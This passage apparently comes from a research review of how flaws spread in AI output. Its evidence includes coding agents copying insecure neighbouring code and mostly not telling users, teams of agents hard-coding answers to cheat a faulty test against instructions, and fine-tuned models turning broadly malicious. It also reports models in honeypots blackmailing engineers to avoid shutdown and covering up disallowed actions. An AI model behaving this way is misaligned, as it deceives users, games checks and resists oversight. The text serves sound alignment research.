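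One task came from OpenSC, a software library for smart cards. The agent had to build the path to a file on a card by adding a two-byte identifier to the parent folder's path. The library stores the path in a fixed amount of memory, so the code should first check that two more bytes will fit. Another file in the project, for a card called MyEID, already had code for the same job. In the safe version of the project, that code included the check `if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)` and, if the bytes would not fit, reported an error and stopped. In the unsafe version, it added the two bytes without checking.

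GPT-5.6 Sol found the MyEID file in both versions and copied its logic. The safe version included a check, which the agent also copied, including the wording of its error message, and the test input did no harm. The same input crashed the program when the agent copied from the unsafe version, which lacked the check. Nothing visible in the good run suggests that the agent used better judgement there, since it announced that it was applying the MyEID block "verbatim".

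Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. The gaps ranged from 25 to 49 points, with the largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91% to 42%. Each agent made 100 attempts in each version, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the attempts covered only 20 tasks from five projects. The average effect in everyday programming is probably smaller, because the researchers chose tasks that had similar code elsewhere. An automatic search found such code for only 253 of the 804 known flaws that a change to one function could fix.

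The 35.4 points include both harm from unsafe code and help from safe code, which can't be separated without a neutral version of these tasks. The two effects were similar in size in the web tasks, but they may not be here.

Memory doesn't explain the gap, since the missing code was the same in both versions of each task. The agents do seem to have recognised some of the projects. In half of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code but couldn't because it had no network access. GLM 5.3, the only agent whose reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its attempts.

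### Only relevant flaws carried over

Sun and colleagues also gave agents neighbours whose only flaws were kinds that the tests for the new application didn't cover. These neighbours changed the application's security only slightly and in no consistent direction. In another experiment, the neighbours had one kind of flaw and were otherwise secure, and agents produced more flaws of that kind. The increases were largest for poorly protected passwords, access to files outside the permitted folder, and web pages that run an attacker's script. Agents did not consistently produce more flaws of other kinds.

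This result is hard to reconcile with the careless-author example, in which one missing check suggests that the author leaves out others. An agent that responded to flawed neighbouring code by imitating a careless programmer should have become careless about everything. These agents seem instead to have picked up particular ways of doing particular jobs. That would also explain why secure neighbouring code helped, since the agents would copy it in the same way as flawed code.

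### "Follow the style" and "be careful"

Developers often tell agents to match the existing code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to follow the project's structure and style, the gap between results in safe and unsafe surrounding code widened for all five agents in the C and C++ tasks, to between 39 and 55 points. In the web tasks, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and its gain from secure neighbouring code also grew. Agents apparently apply a request for consistency to security flaws too, even if the developer meant only layout and names.

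The opposite instruction was "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." In the C and C++ tasks, this reduced the gap for every agent but did not eliminate it. In the web tasks, it eliminated Claude Opus 5's loss from insecure neighbours, reduced GLM 5.3's, and did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's. All three agents also gained less from secure neighbours than when they were told to follow the style. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warning made agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good code from bad.

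A third instruction asked for good security practice without mentioning existing code. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure share from 42% to 68% in the unsafe C and C++ projects, and from 91% to 100% in the safe ones. In the web tasks it greatly improved security even with no neighbours, and secure neighbours then added little or nothing, perhaps because the agents were already doing what the secure examples would have shown them. A general reminder is easy to add and had no obvious downside in these results, but it still left a large gap of 32 points between the safe and unsafe C and C++ projects.

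### Finding the flaw and writing it anyway

The agents could often recognise the flaws they had copied. They named the specific flaw in 69.9% of reviews and cited similar flawed code in 76.5% of explanations. Sun and colleagues asked GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for the review and the explanation in separate copies of the same conversation, so neither answer could influence the other. Rates were similar across the three agents, ranging from 64% to 76% for reviews and from 75% to 79% for explanations.

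The two averages are high enough that the cases must overlap. In at least 46% of cases, the agent could both name the flaw and point to the flawed code it had followed.

An agent might have a good reason to match an unsafe convention, for instance if the user cares more about consistency. But it should then tell the user, and the agents rarely did. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its flawed solutions, and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. The agents may have noticed the flaw and carried on without mentioning it, but it seems more likely that they usually didn't check for it while writing.

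Sun and colleagues suggest adding a review step after an agent finishes its work. The recognition rates make this promising, but the researchers didn't test whether the agents could repair the flaws they found. They also asked for reviews only of flawed solutions, so the results don't show how many false alarms the step would raise.

### A test in which one example hardly mattered

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 149 papers on AI and code security and ran several experiments. In one, they took 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, along with the repaired version of each. They showed six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, either the vulnerable or the repaired version and asked for a new function. They then asked a model whether the new function had the same kind of vulnerability as the original.

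On average, the answer was yes for 45.4% of the new functions after a repaired example and 48.7% after a vulnerable one. The difference ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points across the models and was not statistically significant for any of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that modern models resist picking up vulnerabilities from a single example.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. With 200 functions in each group, the margin of error for one model is about 10 points, so the test could easily miss an effect as large as the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours in Sun and colleagues' web tasks. The results for all six models also moved in the same direction, although these aren't six independent tests because the models worked from the same 200 functions. The results do rule out an effect close to the 35-point gap in the C and C++ tasks.

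Another set of figures in the paper doesn't fit the averages. Wu and colleagues report that the average model produced 47.8 vulnerabilities only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 only after the repaired one. If these counts come from the same 200 functions, the difference is about 8 percentage points, not 3.3.

Wu and colleagues' method of detecting flaws could also have hidden an effect. They used a model to judge the code, whereas Sun and colleagues attacked the finished programs. The model reported some kinds of vulnerability, including several access-control flaws, 100% of the time, so its results for those kinds could not differ between the two groups. Random mistakes on the other kinds would make a real difference look smaller.

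### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that varied the context. The last column shows the increase in flawed code or, for Sun and colleagues, the fall in working and secure solutions.

| Experiment | Code the model could see | What the model had to write | Comparison | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | One added function | Another operation on the same database | Flawed or safe function | 94 |
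| Sun and colleagues, C and C++ | Similar code elsewhere in the project | Code for nearly the same job | Unsafe or safe code | 35.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | One commented-out snippet | A replacement for that snippet | Defective comment or none | 9 to 13 |
| Sun and colleagues, web | Up to five applications | A separate application open to the same flaws | Insecure or secure neighbours | 7.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | One function | A function for a different problem | Vulnerable or repaired function | 3.3 |

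The amount of flawed code can't be the main reason for these differences. One function had a much larger effect on Copilot in 2021 than five whole applications had on the agents of 2026. A single file was also enough in the OpenSC example. More examples strengthened the effect in the web tasks, but only when the type of example stayed the same.

Newer models might have learned to resist bad examples. That would explain why the effect on Copilot was so large, but not why Wu and colleagues found a small effect, because their models were older than the agents that failed in the C and C++ tasks.

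Relevance fits the results better. Wu and colleagues' main prompt asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different field and told the model not to copy the example's exact logic. A missing check on the length of a file path is of little use as a template for a function that doesn't use file paths. Sun and colleagues' irrelevant neighbours also had little effect, even though nothing stopped the agents from copying them.

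There is some evidence against this explanation. Wu and colleagues also tried one prompt that asked for related functionality and another that told the model to mirror the example's error handling, even if the example had none. They describe the results as consistent across all the prompts but give no separate figures. If only relevance mattered, these prompts should have produced a larger effect, unless it was hidden because flaws were detected unreliably.

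The commented-out code is another awkward case, because its effect was modest even though nothing could be more relevant than the exact lines the model has to replace. The effect may have been limited because so many completions had the defect anyway. Programmers also tend to comment out code they no longer want, so a model may have learned to treat it as rejected.

Sun and colleagues have a different explanation for the contrast between their two settings. Agents had to use the surrounding code to do the C and C++ tasks, but they didn't have to read the neighbouring web applications. This is plausible, but the settings also differ in other ways. The C and C++ projects contained code that did almost the same job, which an agent could paste in with few changes. The scoring also differed, because a web application failed if it had any one of several flaws, so copying another flaw couldn't lower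 the score of an application that would have failed anyway. Separating the effects of dependence and similarity would take an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed.

Wu and colleagues drew their examples at random and then asked for something different. In practice, agents may see relevant examples more often because they search for them. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for code that did the same job and followed what it found. In a real repository, an agent that searches well will often find the example it is most likely to copy.

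### From one contribution to many

Sun and colleagues directly observed patterns spreading from existing code into new code. Their experiments stop after one contribution, so the compounding they warn of is still an inference.

None of these experiments shows exaggeration either. In most of them, the code the researchers added was either all flawed or all safe, and new code can't have a flaw more than 100% of the time. The C and C++ projects could contain a mixture, because Sun and colleagues left one version of each project as they found it and classified it by the majority of its similar code. In unsafe projects, the flawed share of that code could be anywhere from half to all. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 58% of its attempts in these projects, which could be above or below the flawed share of the code it could copy from.

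A rough calculation shows how flaws could accumulate in a mixed codebase. If every failure counts as a flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol's new code was flawed 9% of the time in safe surroundings and 58% of the time in unsafe ones. This estimate assumes that none of the safe surrounding code was flawed, that all of the unsafe surrounding code was, and that the rate rises linearly with the share of surrounding code that is flawed. In a project where half of the relevant code is flawed, about 34% of the new code would be flawed, so the project's overall rate would slowly fall until it settled at about 18%. A project that started with no flaws would rise to the same rate. In both cases, the number of flaws would keep growing as the project grew.

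The real relationship may not be a straight line. If an agent usually follows whichever version it finds most often, a project that is already mostly flawed could settle much closer to 58%. The calculation also assumes that agents treat agent-written code like any other code and that nobody fixes the flaws.

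## Experiments that put earlier machine output in front of a model

A model's own output becomes part of its context when its answers stay in the conversation or when later sessions open code that an agent saved in a repository. An error can lead to others because later work builds on it. For example, a wrong subtotal makes every later total wrong. Errors in the context can also make a model more likely to get steps wrong that it would otherwise get right, which researchers call self-conditioning. The two effects look much the same in a model's output, so telling them apart requires experiments that change only the earlier output.

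### Repetition loops

In the oldest known case, a model gets stuck repeating itself. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more often a sentence has appeared, the more likely a model is to repeat it. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), a model at first gave "A" a 3% chance of following "Answer is". After the researchers repeated "Answer is A" several times, the chance rose to almost 100%.

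Loops became less common as instruction-tuned models improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave such models competition mathematics problems and always chose the most likely next token. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model whose answers it was trained on. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping.

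Leading models now seldom get stuck in repetition loops on ordinary questions. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested 12 company-hosted setups, and nine never looped on two standard benchmarks. On long calculations and puzzles chosen to trigger loops, the 12 setups looped 5% to 23% of the time. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) still found loops in several open models. A common fix is to penalise tokens that have already appeared, but a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

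A model may loop because it keeps meeting the same hard step and failing in the same way, so a loop doesn't prove that the earlier output caused the later output. Pipis and colleagues trained small models to find paths through artificial graphs and recorded each model's second choice at a junction, which the software never acted on. On consecutive visits to the junction, the first choice stayed the same 80% of the time and the second choice 60%. The models never saw themselves make the second choice, so some of its persistence came from what they had learned.

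*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) directly tested how earlier output affects models that hold spoken conversations. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. The model used the word more often when they had inserted it more times.

### A running total with planted mistakes

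In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on errors, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

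Some of this decline would occur even if the model's accuracy on each turn stayed constant. A model with a 99% chance of getting each turn right has a 37% chance of finishing 100 turns without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell as the task went on.

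Accuracy could have dropped because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any drop since turn 1 comes from length. If accuracy at turn 100 then falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, length can't explain that further drop, because only the answers have changed.

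Many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, and accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled length better. Those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they also became less accurate as Sinha and colleagues added errors. The researchers suggest this is because larger models are better at continuing whatever is in their context, an explanation that also fits the early tests of Codex.

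An ideal predictor would also react to errors, as the careless-author example showed, but its average error rate would stay level as it read its own output. In the running-sum task, the average rate rose from turn to turn when models worked from their own answers. The growing length of the conversation probably caused some of the new errors, and each of these made further errors more likely, so errors compounded within a single conversation. The results don't show how much each cause contributed to the rise.

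A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones even when they aren't mistakes, and the effect can carry over to a different task. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question shifts its answer to a different question later, even when it isn't asked to be consistent. In the smaller models, ten attention heads accounted for the whole effect, but in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40% of it.

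### Thinking, forgetting and checking

Thinking before answering removed self-conditioning in the one model family where Sinha and colleagues tested it fully. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to write out their working did not remove the effect. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer rather than a plausible continuation. Or the models may have been less influenced by earlier turns because the software deleted their reasoning from those turns and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

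A model also reads its own reasoning as it writes, so a mistake in one step can lead to mistakes later. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in one step of a model's reasoning and had the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and ended with a wrong answer in 28%. A language model classified the cases for these figures. Classifying them with a simpler set of rules gave 43% wrong answers, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the model often recovered by either count.

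Dropping old turns also helped. Sinha and colleagues let a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept going. This works for a running sum because each step needs only the latest total. But an agent halfway through changing a large program may need to know what it did fifty steps ago, including what went wrong.

Asking the models to re-check the previous total on every turn, and recalculate it if necessary, was not enough. Gemma models did better at first, but the checks used up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

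It is harder to say how often self-conditioning explains failures in ordinary use. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on a test of general assistance, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a text-based household game. But an agent may also repeat a bad search because it can't generate a better one, so these figures may include failures that self-conditioning didn't cause.

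*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives firmer evidence for small models that call tools. The record of a failed call could make a model more likely to try the same call again. This effect was about 28 times as strong after two failures as after one, and about 56 times after three. Repeating the failed call inside the error message, as Python does by default, roughly doubled the likelihood that the model would try it again.

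### Carrying an error forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a similar task separately, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking turned off. At each of 400 steps, the model read a record containing a code and two numbers. It had to increase a counter by one, add the two numbers, and flag the code if it had appeared before.

Across 20 runs, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in handling the current record showed no clear rise. But the chance of a first error in recognising old codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It also rose in runs that had been free of any error until then, so some late failures apparently occur without an earlier mistake, although that comparison rests on only five late errors on each of two machines.

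Serval then changed the counter in one of the model's own answers to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, adding one each time. It had not become worse at counting, since every later step would be correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used for single turns.

The remedy is different too, because the model needed the right number and not better habits. When Serval stated the true count before every later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. A single reminder was much less reliable. In another experiment, irrelevant text before each message made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs, and Serval gave one correct reminder after the first failure. Four runs then stayed correct to the end, four recovered and relapsed, and five never recovered. (One recovered only briefly, and one was too close to the end to judge.)

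### Agents that build on agent-written code

Starting a new conversation clears a model's earlier answers but not the code it has saved. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such code makes later work harder. Using a method they call CodeThread, they removed the bodies of functions from real projects, had an agent write new ones, and kept only those that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then had to resolve a further issue, once starting from the agent's code and once from the developers' code.

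Across four models and four benchmarks, agents resolved fewer issues on agent-written code than on the developers' code in 12 of 16 comparisons. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0%, on a benchmark with long changes across several files. Some of the other figures come from very few tasks, such as GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on one benchmark, which was a difference of two tasks out of 16. Still, when only one of the two versions led to a solution, it was the developers' version 64% of the time.

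Patel and colleagues found little sign that untidy code explained the difference. None of four standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length predicted which version would do better. The best predictor in the inherited code was a change in how it handled bad input or errors, such as an agent's function returning an empty value where the developers' function would have raised an error. Such changes raised by 83% the odds that only the developers' version led to a solution.

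Even this explains only part of the gap. When Patel and colleagues had a language model trace the failures, it linked the failing test to one of these changes in about a fifth of cases. The difficulty of the task and the amount of code the agent added in the second step also predicted the result, but all the predictors together accounted for little of the variation.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The study did not filter out faulty work. Every task began in a fresh session, so only the code carried over. The agents never saw the tests that scored them.

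The table gives the success rate on the agents' own code minus the rate on the developers' code, in percentage points.

| Inherited agent code | Pairs | New task only | New task and all earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not already done | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

In the last row, neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The 95% intervals run from −3.8 to +1.6 for the new task and from −0.5 to +6.1 for all tests. The −21.9 in the row above is partly a result of the scoring, which counts an old failure against the agent until someone repairs it. Agents almost never repaired old failures, and only 1.9% of the attempts that started from failing code ended with every test passing.

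In one of the projects, an agent repeated a fault from its own earlier code. It had to add a function that reads a patch from a string, and it split the string in a way that dropped the line endings. Its next task was to make a related part of the program accept strings. It found its earlier code, used the same faulty method and failed again. When it started instead from the developers' version, which handled the string correctly, it used their method and passed. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same with the smart-card library.

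Nobody has counted how many of the losses come from this kind of copying. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next session inherited a missing feature rather than a bad example. The average gap on the new task grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, as expected from compounding. But these are only two measurements, and an accumulation of missing features could produce the same growth.

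The result for clean code also has limits. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that Pan and colleagues selected the cases in which earlier tests passed and did not repair the others. Their comparison therefore can't show how much a repair would help. The agent had also done well so far in the selected cases.

The two studies are in some tension, because all of the inherited code in CodeThread had passed the existing tests and agents still did worse on it. The tasks may explain the difference, since SWE-Maintain's projects are small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the typical change affects one file. Tests can also easily miss faults, such as a function that silently returns an empty value.

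The harm these two studies detected came with wrong behaviour, such as a lost line ending or a missing error, and neither study gives much support to the idea that messy code is harmful in itself. This is close to what Sun and colleagues found with insecure neighbouring code, where only flaws relevant to the new job carried over. The nearest thing to an exception is that simpler earlier changes in SWE-Maintain went with more successes on tasks that agents had failed when starting from the developers' code. However, both studies mainly measured whether later tasks succeeded, and they covered only two or three tasks in a row. Patel and colleagues also measured the complexity and length of the code after the second task, but a clumsy style could still spread slowly through a whole project without making a test fail.

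### A teammate's accepted cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when some of that code is written to cheat. The 17 experiments used programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could submit an honest solution, report the faulty test, or cheat, which the instructions forbade. One way to cheat was to write code that checked for the test's input and returned the output the test required.

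When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's last submission and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These agents might be copying a solution that works, or they might be inferring that the rule doesn't really apply. If they were only copying, a statement about how the team accepts work would have no effect without a cheat to copy. If they were only looking for signs that the rule doesn't apply, a cheat with no label would have much less effect. The table combines results from several of Vaid's experiments on the same model.

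| Teammates' work in view | Told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| None | Yes | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat, unlabelled | No | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat, labelled accepted | Yes | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Both explanations seem partly right. Agents cheated after reading the sentence about acceptance, even though they had no example to imitate, and they cheated even more after seeing an example with no sign of approval. The example doesn't test imitation alone, though, because an agent could take a teammate's cheating as a hint that the team tolerates it. The agents also copied the idea more than the text. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

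Disapproval reduced cheating but didn't stop it. The cheating rate fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Permission alone can't easily explain this. Knowing a method that works can't fully explain it either, because a warning from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents, even though they could still see the cheat. When the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite the same kind of warning.

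Some agents may also have mistaken the faulty test for the real requirement. A note saying that the test was wrong cut GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 86% to 44%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%.

In one of these experiments, agents exaggerated a pattern in their context. The record they saw listed six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and 61 of the 80 agents cheated too, so a pattern in 17% of the examples appeared in 76% of the output. The agents had a reason to prefer the rare example, since it was the only one that passed the test. A model can copy a single shortcut that seems to work even when most examples in its context are honest attempts that failed.

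Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings, but reached only 12% when they did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The rise looks like compounding, though some of it may have come from seeing others fail, since in a separate experiment seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

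Agents were more likely to cheat when an earlier accepted cheat was still in their context. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%.

The effect also depended on the model. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts. This was probably not because it couldn't work out how to cheat, since it had identified the problem and had a working cheat to copy. Its training may have taught it to put the rule above the example, but Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and notes that another team had found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheat.

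## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Flawed code in the context can affect a model only while it stays there, but a flawed training example changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later conversation, including those about other subjects. To test this, researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a chosen set of examples) and then ask it about other subjects. They have also trained models for several rounds on text that earlier models generated, to find out which patterns grow and which disappear.

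### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

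Betley and colleagues used two controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the requests presented it as material for a security course. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the reason for writing them seems to matter.

This is a case of spread, since the training data contained no praise of dictators. It also went much further than what Sun and colleagues observed, where insecure code in an agent's context led only to the same kinds of flaw. One possible reason is that an agent isn't responsible for code it finds in a repository, whereas fine-tuning presents all 6,000 flawed answers as the assistant's own.

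Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers from any field, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

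The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect depended on the share that was incorrect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Two hundred harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. However, stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones, according to Qureshi (2026), who summarises an interview with the researcher Owain Evans.

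### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that the model can already play a malicious character and fine-tuning makes it more likely to do so. This resembles the careless-author example, in which each missing check raised the chance that the author was careless. Thousands of security flaws suggest an assistant that means harm, unless there is an innocent reason for them, such as a security course.

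Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can try to interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened each one in the original model. Ten affected misalignment especially strongly. The strongest of these was most active on text associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

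*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that the researchers identified before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to use something the model learned earlier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, likewise report that fine-tuning reuses functions that individual neurons acquired in pretraining.

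Another possibility is that narrow training weakens the safety training a model received earlier, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests as in the safety-trained version. That model had less safety training to lose, so this can't be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Both changes could happen together.

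It is less clear which training text taught the model these characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The two sets of text differ in both author and format, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. A plausible explanation is that malicious answers teach the model that the assistant is a villain, rather than only teaching it how villains behave, as stories do.

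Models can become misaligned even without seeing bad answers written by someone else. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. The model received only a score as feedback, yet it became misaligned on unrelated questions. It sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Rewarding behaviour that fitted an existing pattern had made that pattern more common.

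### Advice, documents and stories

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow lesson, good behaviour might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used honeypots, which are fictional situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases across three honeypots covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

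The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged the model to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but it now tended to explain why. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

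A very different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked equally well. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Unlike in the honeypots, the assistant had no tools and never had to act. Most of the improvement depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the starting point.

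Training on honeypots did not improve results on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained to give advice had the audit's best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had also trained on artificial honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but this is less impressive given that Haiku 4.5 had trained on situations like it.

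Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, before teaching it to hold conversations. Training on a large collection of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. The honeypot then reads like the start of a dramatic story, and the model continues it as science fiction often would. In support, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. The experiments show that new stories can change the model's behaviour, but they don't prove that old stories caused the original problem. Kutasov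 and colleagues are also unsure what makes a story effective, and say that any portrayal of a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

The same refusal to sabotage or blackmail had different effects here depending on how well the assistant explained it, much as the same insecure code had different effects in Betley and colleagues' experiment depending on why someone wanted it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both models identical examples of good behaviour. The models drew different values from those examples.

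Good results in tests don't guarantee good behaviour in use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, argues that the company increasingly needs such work to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on larger models, although researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems.

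### How rare cases vanish over several rounds

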